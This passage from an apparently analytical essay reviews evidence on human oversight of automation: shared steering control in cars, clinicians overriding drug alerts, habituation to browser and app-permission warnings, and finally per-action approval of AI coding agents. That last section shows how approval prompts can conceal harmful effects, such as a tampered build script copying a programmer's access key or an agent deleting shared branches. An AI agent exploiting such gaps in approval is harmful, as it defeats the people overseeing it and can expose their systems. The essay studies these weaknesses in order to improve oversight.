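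Abbink replies that shared control is meant to keep people ready to catch errors, and that small improvements in steering are a secondary benefit. This addresses the complaint about modest performance, but there must also be evidence that shared control keeps people ready. Abbink and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that nobody had shown that haptic guidance preserves skills over the long term, and Petermeijer noted in the later debate that a driver can have both hands on the wheel and still be thinking about something else.

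### When the automation steers the wrong way

Abbink's best evidence on catching errors comes from a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and others, in which a sensor failed silently just before a bend. Drivers sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those using traded automation drove off the road. De Winter objected that the scenario combined an unlikely failure with the worst possible moment for it. Even if such failures are rare, shared control may still help when they happen.

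George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested silent failures in heavier traffic. The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and steered while the car overtook slower vehicles at 50 km/h. Each person drove four trials with shared control and four with traded control, and in every trial the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. With traded control, the automation released the steering wheel when the driver applied more than 0.2 N·m of torque and gradually took it back after the driver had eased off for a second.

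With shared control, people reacted sooner and needed less force at the peak, by 0.57 standard deviations. The minimum time to collision was 0.35 standard deviations longer. This last measure is the most useful, because the researchers identified drivers' reactions differently for the two systems, which could explain part of the difference in reaction time. The experiment also probably kept drivers alert, since they knew the automation might fail and it did so in every trial, each of which lasted less than two minutes. The results are therefore weak evidence of how someone would react after a year in a car that has steered well.

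George and colleagues measured conflict from the torques that driver and automation applied in opposite directions, and found that shared control did not clearly reduce it. The more conflict there was, the less people felt that the car understood them. Some said that control felt taken away rather than shared when forces went against their intentions, and one felt less responsible when the wheel seemed to force a move. Drivers liked gentle forces that matched their plans.

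Conflict with the guidance may lead people to switch it off, but the alternatives can annoy them too. In a 2017 survey by Kidd and others, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance, which pushes on the wheel, less than adaptive cruise control. But in a test-track study by Petermeijer and others, where the system steered uncomfortably close to a parked car, drivers preferred pushing against shared guidance to taking over completely.

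De Winter's strongest evidence concerns emergencies. In a 2020 simulator study by Bhardwaj, Lu and others, the automation steered around a pedestrian or, when the researchers made it fail, into oncoming traffic. Let *r* be the share of emergencies in which the automation steers correctly. If nobody can override it, it crashes in the remaining 1 − *r*. With shared control, drivers crash in a share *c* of the cases in which the guidance is right and a share *a* of those in which it is wrong, so

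crash rate with shared control = *rc* + (1 − *r*)*a*

Shared control is safer than automation alone only if drivers correct more bad manoeuvres than they spoil good ones, which means (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) must be greater than *rc*. De Winter assumed that the automation was right 99% of the time and calculated 10 crashes per 1,000 emergencies with automation alone, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

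De Winter added that automation alone would still do best if it were right only 75% of the time. His figures imply that, at that accuracy, it would outperform strong guidance only if drivers crashed in more than about 86% of the cases in which the guidance steered them into traffic. Drivers would then hardly be able to override the guidance, which defeats the purpose of sharing control. The automation in this comparison also disconnected the steering wheel, so the study did not test a handover. The study is good evidence for leaving some emergency manoeuvres to a reliable machine, but not for handing control back to a driver who has been looking away.

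### Using shared control to smooth a takeover

A car can also use shared control for a few seconds after a takeover request, when drivers who have been looking away tend to steer roughly. Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, tested this in a moving simulator with 30 drivers and 600 takeovers. The car drove itself at 100 km/h while the driver played Angry Birds on a screen to one side. It then requested a takeover, giving the driver five or seven seconds to avoid a stationary vehicle ahead. When the driver intervened, the automation either released the wheel completely (traded control) or reduced its force but kept helping the driver change lanes (shared control).

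With shared control, the drivers' paths varied less, peak sideways acceleration was lower, and the car left the collision course earlier. But drivers left less space when they passed the stationary vehicle. The guidance always planned a four-second lane change. With a five-second budget, drivers took about two seconds to respond, which left only three. The guidance was therefore still steering towards the middle of the next lane when the car reached the stationary vehicle, and it opposed drivers who tried to turn more sharply. Torque conflicts were larger with the shorter budget.

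Four drivers crashed under traded control and one under shared control. This is poor evidence that the guidance helped, because all five drivers failed to react in time, and the guidance changed only after the driver intervened. The comparison at seven seconds is also flawed. Because of a logging error, 45 of the 150 traded-control takeovers that were meant to give drivers seven seconds gave them five, and van Dintel had to count these as urgent cases.

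The experiment suggests that haptic guidance can steady a driver's first movements but cannot make someone look up from a game sooner. To help in an urgent takeover, the guidance also has to adjust its path to the time left. Guidance that follows a fixed path can push against the driver's steering just when a sharp turn is needed.

### When sharing is impossible

Some emergencies leave no time for a person to contribute. Automatic emergency braking may not start until a collision is less than 0.8 seconds away, and a driver who only looks up then cannot usefully adjust the pedal. Shared control also requires hands on the control. A driver holding a tablet cannot feel the wheel, so Level 3 driving has to begin with traded control even if the takeover ends with shared control.

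In other cases the person has time but lacks information. Vreugdenhil, Barendswaard and colleagues (2019), in *Complementing Haptic Shared Control With Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*, note that a force on the wheel conveys only the automation's current action, not the one planned for a few seconds later. A driver who feels a sudden push to the left may not know whether the car has detected a hazard or made a mistake. They therefore explored adding a visual display. The display helps only if the driver has time to look at it and the automation has detected the hazard.

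Petermeijer proposes a compromise in which the driver and the car trade control where the road is simple and the car can give long notice or stop safely by itself, and share it where the automation's limits are harder to predict, as in towns. In the most complex traffic, the person would have to drive alone. This division is sensible but still a hypothesis, and the boundaries will move as automation improves.

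Shared control also needs a control with intermediate positions. Two forces on a steering wheel can settle on an angle between 0 and 20 degrees, but there is no comparable midpoint when a doctor decides whether to prescribe a drug, or when a person directs a software agent that is about to delete a file.

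## Drug safety alerts in hospitals

A doctor who enters a prescription that triggers a safety alert must either change the order or override the alert. Doctors who see many alerts may start dismissing them without reading them, a form of reflexive approval. Researchers have counted overrides in hospitals for more than twenty years, but the counts are harder to interpret than they seem.

### From order to override

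The prescribing software compares each new order with the patient's record. It alerts the prescriber if the new drug interacts with one the patient already takes, if the patient has a recorded allergic reaction to the drug or its chemical relatives, or if the dose is outside a permitted range, which may depend on the patient's weight or kidney function. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* describes interaction alerts as messages that explain the interaction and its possible harm, often with advice to monitor the patient, change the dose or stop a drug.

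The effort needed to override an alert depends on its design. A passive alert needs no response. With a soft stop, the prescriber usually only has to acknowledge the alert, though some systems also require a reason from a menu. A hard stop blocks the order, or lets it through only after a substantial step such as a call to a pharmacist, according to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*.

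This simple matching ignores much of what a doctor knows. The patient may have taken the flagged drug for years without trouble, or the doctor may already have ordered the blood tests that make a risky combination acceptable.

### Overrides and inappropriate overrides

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. For drug interaction alerts alone, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined the available results and found an average override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

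One of the largest single studies, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022), covered 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians overrode 95% of them. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients.

An override is inappropriate if the clinician should have acted on the alert. To identify these cases, pharmacists or doctors check a sample of patients' charts against criteria based on guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. The range was 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for interaction alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with 3.2% to over 90% of overrides judged inappropriate.

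Reviewers in the same study usually agreed closely, so much of this spread probably comes from differences between hospitals, alerts and criteria. Sampling also affects the results. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices, found 68% of overrides of drug interaction alerts appropriate, but it sampled overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often.

The share of alerts that clinicians override can be much higher than the share they override wrongly. Becker's Hospital Review reported on a study by Karen Nanji and others at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode 73% of alerts and reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate. Clinicians therefore wrongly dismissed about 29 of every 100 alerts. Their response to kidney-related alerts was a serious weakness, as only 2.2% of those overrides were appropriate.

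Inappropriate overrides seem to be more dangerous than appropriate ones. In an intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues include, reviewers found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The comparison is observational, and the patients whose alerts were inappropriately overridden may have been sicker. Most inappropriate overrides led to no such event.

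### How many alerts are correct

The share of alerts that point to a real hazard is their positive predictive value. It depends on how common hazards are (*p*), the share of hazards that trigger an alert (the sensitivity, *s*) and the share of safe orders that also trigger one (the false-positive rate, *f*):

positive predictive value = *sp*/[*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

Suppose 1% of orders are hazardous, the software detects 95% of them, and it wrongly flags 5% of safe orders. Among 10,000 orders, 100 are hazardous and 95 of those trigger an alert. The other 9,900 orders are safe, but 495 of them also trigger an alert. Only 95 of the 590 alerts, or 16%, are correct.

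A clinician who judged every alert perfectly would therefore override 84% of them, which is more than the average that O'Sullivan and colleagues found. But a clinician who overrode the same number at random would look much the same in the statistics:

| | Perfect judgement | Random overriding |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 495 of 590 (84%) | 495 of 590 (84%) |
| Overrides that are appropriate | 100% | 84% |
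| Real hazards overridden | 0 of 95 | 80 of 95 |

The clinician who overrides alerts at random dismisses 80 real hazards, yet a reviewer would judge 84% of the overrides appropriate, because most of the alerts were wrong. A high share of appropriate overrides is therefore weak evidence that clinicians read the alerts. The share of correct alerts that clinicians acted on is a better test, but few studies report it.

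EHRIntelligence, a trade news site, reported that clinicians overrode all 37,100 alerts that recommended a change of dose. Reviewers judged 90.5% of the overrides appropriate but only 12.5% of the alerts appropriate, so clinicians who read none of the alerts would have scored about as well.

An alert can also be correct but irrelevant to the patient. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), reviewers rated the content of most alerts as appropriate, but many were not relevant to the patient's situation. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022), 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, but the researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

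In the example, cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% raises the predictive value from 16% to 49%, whereas detecting every hazard raises it only to 17%.

### Overload, repetition and fatigue

Clinicians and researchers often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, where people dismiss alerts because they get too many or too many irrelevant ones. But few measure it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined a measure of alert fatigue. They argue that fatigue should lead people to override all types of alert at similar rates. If clinicians wrongly dismiss mostly one type, they may have misjudged its importance, and a clearer message might help more than fewer alerts.

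Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for falling acceptance of alerts. One was overload, where people have too much information to pick out what matters. The other was desensitisation, where people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. The study followed 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York for three and a half years, during which they received about 1.27 million clinical reminders, such as those for vaccines or screening, and about 326,000 drug alerts.

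Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. These are relative changes, so two extra reminders per visit would cut a 20% acceptance rate to about 10%. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

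The 30% and 10% figures apply to reminders, not drug alerts. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, which left little room for a further fall. The effect of repetition was of similar size but not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Nearly a third of drug alerts were repeats, and clinicians who overrode an alert the first time overrode 99.9% of its repeats. That could be sensible, because an alert about a combination that was safe for a patient in March may contain no new information in June.

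Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians became desensitised to six new reminders. Acceptance clearly declined for only one, about flu vaccination, probably because patients seen later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year, so they may have become used to alerts in general before the new reminders began. An earlier experiment with alerts prompting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial did find a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

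The study compared clinicians with one another, so it cannot prove that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. Clinicians who got more reminders may have had more complicated patients, though the link remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' other illnesses.

### Removing and ranking alerts

Removing irrelevant alerts should help if they crowd out useful ones. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant interaction alerts. But removing alerts that pharmacists always override lowers the rate even if they pay no more attention to the rest. If they accept 70 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 that they always overrode, they then accept 70 of 500, and the override rate falls from 93% to 86% without any change in their decisions.

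Counting the drugs patients are given avoids this problem. In a trial of 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units, the software alerted doctors only to interactions that were high-risk in intensive care. The units adopted it in random order. After adjustment, the number of high-risk drug combinations given to patients fell by 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) also lists a shorter stay in intensive care among the trial's benefits. The trial is the best evidence for selective alerts, but four of the nine units had used no interaction alerts before, so part of the benefit may have come from introducing alerts rather than removing irrelevant ones.

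Hospitals can also keep the less important alerts but make them easier to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a Shanghai hospital with three levels of alert. In 2024, the software flagged about 124,000 of 2.6 million prescriptions:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
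| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The alert levels covered different kinds of error, so the design of the alert does not explain the whole difference. Doctors may have changed more prescriptions at the warning level because the errors were more obvious. Doctors ignored 99% of the reminders, so the hospital could probably remove most of them with little effect on prescribing.

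Ranking also depends on pharmacists assigning each hazard the right level. Poly and colleagues suggest hard stops for interaction, kidney and age-related alerts, and softer alerts for allergies, because reviewers judged most allergy overrides appropriate. But at the two Saudi hospitals, allergy alerts were among those that clinicians most often overrode inappropriately. A hospital that followed the general advice without checking its own records could weaken the alerts its patients most needed.

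### Reasons and hard stops

Asking prescribers for a reason is meant to make them think before they override an alert, but it produces poor records. At the Saudi hospitals, 37.7% of overrides had no reason attached. Elsewhere, "will monitor" is among the most common choices, but Poly and colleagues point out that nobody confirmed that the doctors then monitored the patient. In one case they describe, a doctor overrode an alert about the antibiotic vancomycin, saying the patient had tolerated it before, and the patient developed a rash. Prescribers can click a ready-made reason without thinking about it, much as the operators Bainbridge described filled in plant logs without taking in the numbers.

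Alerts may not need to demand a response. Bell and colleagues found that all four studies of passive alerts reported better prescribing, but none was a randomised trial, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Hard stops have a much larger effect on prescribing. Brian Strom and others at the University of Pennsylvania tested one on orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The combination greatly increases the risk of bleeding. According to Penn Medicine, the "nearly hard stop" blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either this alert or the hospitals' usual check by a pharmacist.

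The desired response was not reordering the drug within ten minutes, and clinicians gave it to 57.2% of the hard stops and 13.5% of the alerts in the control group. But after six months the university's ethics board ended the trial because four patients who needed one of the drugs had received it late. Two needed the antibiotic and two needed warfarin. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the hard stop would so obviously work that denying it to the control group would be unethical.

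Penn Medicine said that none of the four patients was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people". Either way, the trial's measure of success could not detect the problem, because it also counted giving up on a necessary drug as the desired response.

Across 194 hard stops, the alert produced about 85 more desired responses than the usual procedure would have, or roughly 21 for each delayed treatment. The trial did not establish how many of those 85 patients would have bled, so it is unclear whether the benefit justified the delays. A hard stop is easiest to justify when the drug combination is almost never right and an expert can quickly approve an exception.

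### Machine-learning filters

Hospitals can train software to predict which alerts matter for a particular patient instead of choosing alerts by hand. A study summarised by AHRQ PSNet's *The potential for leveraging machine learning to filter medication alerts* found that such a filter could cut alerts at one medical centre by 54%. In *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found ten studies of these methods in hospitals, but the alerts had been put into use in only two of them.

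*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, a machine-learning system called MedAware generated nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older system, and that these alerts were five times more clinically relevant. If that means the share of relevant alerts was five times as large, MedAware produced only about a twentieth as many relevant alerts in total. Some of the missing alerts may have been repeats, and in a separate study at two Boston hospitals, 68% of MedAware's alerts concerned problems that the existing software would not have flagged. But the Sheba figures do not show whether MedAware missed hazards that the older system caught.

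*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that software trained on clinicians' past responses may perpetuate their mistakes. At the hospital where clinicians overrode every dose alert, a filter trained this way would learn to silence all of them, including the 12.5% that reviewers thought appropriate. Clinicians might then assume an order was safe and fail to act because no alert appeared, which is a form of automation bias.

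Recent trials have mostly measured what clinicians order. Liang et al. (2025) ran a randomised pilot of a machine-learning alert across 9,270 admissions, but the alert was meant to reduce unnecessary repeat blood tests. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had no control group when they studied machine-learning prescription alerts in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*. A randomised trial published in January 2026 and summarised by Consultant360 found that prompts based on behavioural science led doctors to stop more potentially inappropriate drugs for older adults. Stopping such drugs may well prevent injuries, but this finding does not show that fewer patients were injured.

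Older research has the same gap. Of the 69 studies that Bell and colleagues reviewed, 58 reported better prescribing, but only about ten reported what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit. Only 8 of the 13 randomised trials found better prescribing, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies.

*Beyond Human Error* (2026) notes that most evidence on machine-learning filters comes from simulations, and calls for trials that test whether filtered alerts are as safe as unfiltered ones. Such trials would have to be very large. If 1% of admissions lead to a serious drug injury, researchers would need about 39,000 admissions in each group to rule out a rise to 1.2%, with the usual 80% power and 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring the filter safe. Each group would have roughly four times as many admissions as the whole Dutch trial had patients.

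## Browser and operating-system security warnings

A person who sees a security warning can either stop or dismiss it and continue, as a doctor can with a drug alert. Browser makers can count millions of dismissals, but for the most common kind of warning they have no record comparable to a patient's chart that would show which dismissals were mistakes. Their figures are therefore better evidence of how often people dismiss warnings than of how well they decide.

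### What the user has to decide

A secure website identifies itself with a certificate, which the browser checks against a list of trusted authorities. The check fails when an attacker intercepts the connection and poses as the site. It also fails when the site's owner has let the certificate expire, uses one made for a different address, or got it from an authority not on the list. The browser usually cannot distinguish an attack from these mistakes, so it displays a warning and lets the user decide, although most users have even less information than the browser.

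Browser warnings about malware and phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, are very rarely false alarms. Chrome and Firefox base them on a list of dangerous sites that Google maintains. If the user agrees to an app-permission request, the app really will get access to the camera or the contacts list, so the user has to judge whether it needs that access and might misuse it.

Most of these decisions end without visible harm. If one certificate warning in 1,000 comes from a real attack, someone who clicks through 100 of them has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never meeting an attack. Victims may not connect a stolen password with a warning they dismissed weeks earlier, and an app can copy contacts without showing any sign of it. People therefore learn to treat clicking through as safe, much as drivers of Level 2 cars learn that they can look away.

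### Do people ignore all warnings?

Early laboratory studies suggested that people often click through browser security warnings. In a 2006 study by Dhamija and others, 15 of 22 people quickly clicked through a certificate warning without reading it, and only one could later describe its contents. Two later studies found click-through rates of 55% to 80% for a Firefox warning. But in one of these studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

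Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured what people did on their own computers. They used anonymised reports from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share data, covering 25,405,944 warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. The share of warnings that people clicked through varied widely:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
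| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings of five of the six kinds, so it is false that users ignore all warnings. But the sixth kind, Chrome's certificate warning, made up about two-thirds of the total. Weighting each kind's click-through rate by its number of warnings suggests that people clicked through roughly half of all warnings. They heeded warnings most often where the warnings were nearly always right, which is sensible, though the data cannot show whether they had noticed the difference in reliability.

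The 37-point gap between the click-through rates for Chrome's and Firefox's certificate warnings is partly an artefact. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times has a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked access when the certificate check failed on certain important sites, such as PayPal, so its figures leave out warnings that people might have been more likely to heed. That omission could explain up to 15 points of the gap. The Firefox figure is less certain, because it comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings, all shown to people testing pre-release versions.

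Extra clicks probably did not cause the gap between Firefox's and Chrome's click-through rates for certificate warnings, although Firefox required three clicks and Chrome only one. Chrome required more clicks than Firefox for malware and phishing warnings, yet its users clicked through them more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as many times as they need to.

Technical skill did not seem to protect people. Linux users, who are mostly technical, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Linux computers are less prone to malware, but running Linux does not stop people from typing a password into a fake website.

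Response times suggest that many people gave the certificate warning little thought. Of those who clicked through in Chrome, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, whereas it took 3.5 seconds for the same share of those who turned back to decide. People also responded fastest to the most common error:

| Certificate error in Chrome | Share of warnings | Click-through rate | Time by which about half had responded |
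|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 s |
| Wrong name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 s |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 s |

Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue. Another explanation is that a site whose certificate has an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so regular visitors may have already decided to trust the site. Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment that controls how often people see a warning.

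### Habituation in the brain and the eyes

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus through repetition. Unlike general tiredness, it is specific to the repeated stimulus and similar ones. The response recovers at least partly after a break. A group of researchers, mostly at Brigham Young University in Utah, has studied habituation with brain scans, eye tracking and records of mouse movements.

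In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 22 people while they looked at 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screenshots, six times each. Activity in visual areas kept falling over the six showings. Some regions, including one associated with arousal, responded more strongly to warnings than to screenshots, but the response to warnings in those regions faded just as much, so recognising something as a warning did not prevent habituation to it.

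Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), followed 15 people over a working week. Each day the participants lay in a scanner and rated the severity of 40 warnings, each shown four times. Half the warnings always looked the same. The others were polymorphic, changing their appearance by adding a symbol, turning the background red, jiggling or zooming in.

An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. The average fell from 9.1 per warning on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. In the researchers' statistical model, people made about 0.76 fewer fixations on the fourth showing of a day than on the first, and recovered about 0.37, roughly half of that decline, overnight. The brain scans showed significant recovery after the first three nights but not after the fourth. Fixations fell about a third more slowly for the polymorphic warnings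 but did not recover any better overnight.

In other experiments by the group, changing a warning's appearance also slowed habituation. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016) reports this effect in brain scans of 25 people and in the mouse movements of 80 others. *Your Memory is Working Against You* (Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues, 2016) reports it in eye-tracking data, and adds that habituation began after only a few exposures.

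These measurements do not show that people made worse decisions. Someone who recognises a familiar warning may need only a glance to respond correctly.

### From less attention to worse decisions

To test decisions, Vance and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 102 students on the students' own Android phones. Every weekday, the students had to install and rank three apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting photos or charging purchases to a credit card, and used a quiz to check that they knew this rule.

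The students saw an average of 4.7 permission screens a day, and about a third of the screens included a dangerous request. At first, the students refused 87% of the dangerous requests. After three weeks, the 55 students whose screens always looked the same refused 55%, while the 47 whose screens varied in appearance (polymorphic screens) refused 76%.

For a typical student with unchanging screens, and leaving aside recovery after breaks, the researchers' model gives the probability *p* of refusing a dangerous request after *n* screens as

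ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = 2.08 − 0.027*n*

This gives an 89% probability of refusing at the start and 55% after 70 screens. Each screen lowers the odds of refusing by 2.7%, a change too small to notice from one day to the next, compared with about 1.2% for polymorphic screens. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of refusing, but this estimate is imprecise and would narrowly miss statistical significance in the usual two-sided test.

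The experiment is good evidence that people's behaviour can get worse over weeks even when they know the rule, but it is less clear evidence of the cause. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so they may have learned that the danger was not real. Vance and colleagues reply that this was also true of the polymorphic group, which kept refusing most dangerous requests. That supports a role for habituation, though students in both groups may also have learned to worry less.

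The researchers also analysed only the dangerous requests. Without the refusal rate for safe apps, the results cannot show whether students became worse at telling dangerous requests from safe ones or just more willing to install anything. Vigilance research had the same difficulty separating sensitivity from response criterion.

### Learning to dismiss warnings never seen before

Android users received an average of about 26 notifications a day in one study of 40,191 people, and few such notifications concern security. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested whether habituation to these routine messages carries over to security warnings. They asked 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. Some saw a security warning after the first picture, while others saw it after the fifteenth, having dismissed 14 routine messages about their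 score.

The routine messages looked much like a website's request for the user's location. In the statistical model, people who had dismissed them clicked through the location request 46% of the time, compared with 25% for those who had not. For a similar-looking request to install a browser extension, the rates were 39% and 25%. Two warnings that looked different drew no more clicks after the routine messages than before. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because people took just as long to respond to a picture of a yellow duck when it came fifteenth as when it came first. The four warnings also differed in subject, so appearance may not explain the whole contrast.

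A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), supports the finding with two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. It reports that designers can reduce the carry-over by making security warnings look different from routine notifications or having people respond to them differently. This conflicts with the usual advice to make all of a system's messages look alike.

### Android's permission screens

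Until 2015, Android showed users a list of everything an app wanted to access before they installed it. They had to accept the whole list or do without the app. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the laboratory group, 42% did not know the lists existed.

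Few people understood the permission lists. Only 3% of survey participants correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed, such as whether an app that can read a calendar can also change it. In the laboratory, 24% of participants understood permissions competently, and 20% could describe in detail an occasion when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues thought this minority might protect others by writing reviews that criticised intrusive apps.

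Habituation alone cannot explain these results, because people who don't know that a list exists or what its terms mean would not choose well even the first time they saw it. The list also appeared at a bad time, after users had decided to get the app but before they had seen what it did.

Since Android 6.0, apps have been able to request a permission when they need it. For example, an app can ask for camera access when the user first tries to take a picture, and the user can refuse and still keep the app. The timing helps explain the request, but the prompt interrupts the user's task, and an app that needs several permissions may show several prompts in a row.

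The attention rates from 2012 were measured on the old lists and are weak evidence about these newer prompts. Cao (2020) studied permission decisions by 1,780 people in ten countries over 30 days and compared them with what the users expected apps to request. This comparison is more informative than a count of approvals, because someone who quickly lets a map app see their location may still have made a good decision.

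### Four ways to improve warnings

Showing fewer warnings reduces habituation and false alarms. Chrome could have shown fewer in 2013 by remembering trusted sites, as Firefox did. Akhawe and Felt also discuss systems that check certificates by comparing what different computers on the internet see. These systems could remove the untrusted-issuer warnings, which made up 38% to 56% of certificate warnings, depending on the browser and how it counted them.

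The evidence for clearer text is weaker. Chrome showed the reason for a certificate warning on the main page, and click-through rates differed by 24 percentage points between errors. Firefox showed the reason only in a later dialog, where people confirmed their choice at similar rates whatever the error. The wording on Chrome's main page may therefore have affected decisions, but people most often dismissed the untrusted-issuer error, which Chrome treated as the most serious. Links to further explanation hardly matter, since people opened them on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings.

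A warning's appearance has a larger effect. In 2014 Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning with visual cues that favoured the safe choice, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. The redesign changed the behaviour of millions of users, but it made the warning more persuasive about harmless errors as well as attacks. Like the hard stop that delayed some patients' drugs, it may have kept people from sites they needed.

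A more insistent design can also annoy people. Indiana University's *Fear as a Complex Emotion* (2025) summarises a study of mobile security notifications in which people tended to follow the advice if they felt more fear than irritation, and to reject it if they felt more irritation. Polymorphic warnings kept their advantage for three weeks in the student experiment, which is too short to rule out growing irritation over years of use.

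Safer defaults protect people whether or not they are paying attention. When a reputable page contained an advertisement from a dangerous site, Firefox silently blocked the advertisement, which stopped the attack and left the user nothing to decide. Chrome instead covered the whole page with a malware warning. Akhawe and Felt think this explains why the click-through rate for Chrome's malware warning varied between 11% and 25% from week to week, since people doubted warnings about sites they trusted.

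Safer defaults are the best remedy where software can identify the danger reliably and block it with little disruption. They are less useful for app permissions, because the right answer depends on what the person wants the app to do. A phone can block microphone access by default, but the user still has to decide whether to grant an app's request for it.

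## Per-action approval of AI coding agents

An AI coding agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, so it can ask to do almost anything the programmer could do at the keyboard. A phone app, by contrast, can request only the permissions on a fixed list, such as access to the camera or contacts. Under per-action approval, the agent stops before each action that might do harm and displays an approval prompt, where the person allows or refuses the action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026.

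### Four prompts in one session

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to upgrade a software library, check that the program still works and "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of changes to the code, and the programmer's team keeps branches on a shared server as well as on individual computers. During the session, the agent requests permission for four commands:

| Command | What the reviewer can infer | What the reviewer cannot infer |
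|---|---|---|
| `sed -i 's/1.4/1.5/' config.toml` | It replaces text in one settings file. | Which lines will change. The full stop in "1.4" matches any character, so a time limit of 104 would become 1.5. |
| `cargo build` | It compiles the program. | What the scripts inside the program's libraries do during compilation. |
| `python3 setup.py` | It runs a script with a routine name. | What the script does. |
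| `git push origin --delete old-parser login-fix` | It deletes two branches from the shared server. | Whether a colleague still needs them. |

The programmer could settle the doubt about the `sed` command by opening the settings file. The build and setup commands are harder to judge because they start other programs, and the prompt does not list what those programs do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, gives both commands as examples. If an attacker had tampered with one of the libraries, its build script could copy the key that gives the programmer access to other computers, while the prompt showed only an ordinary build command.

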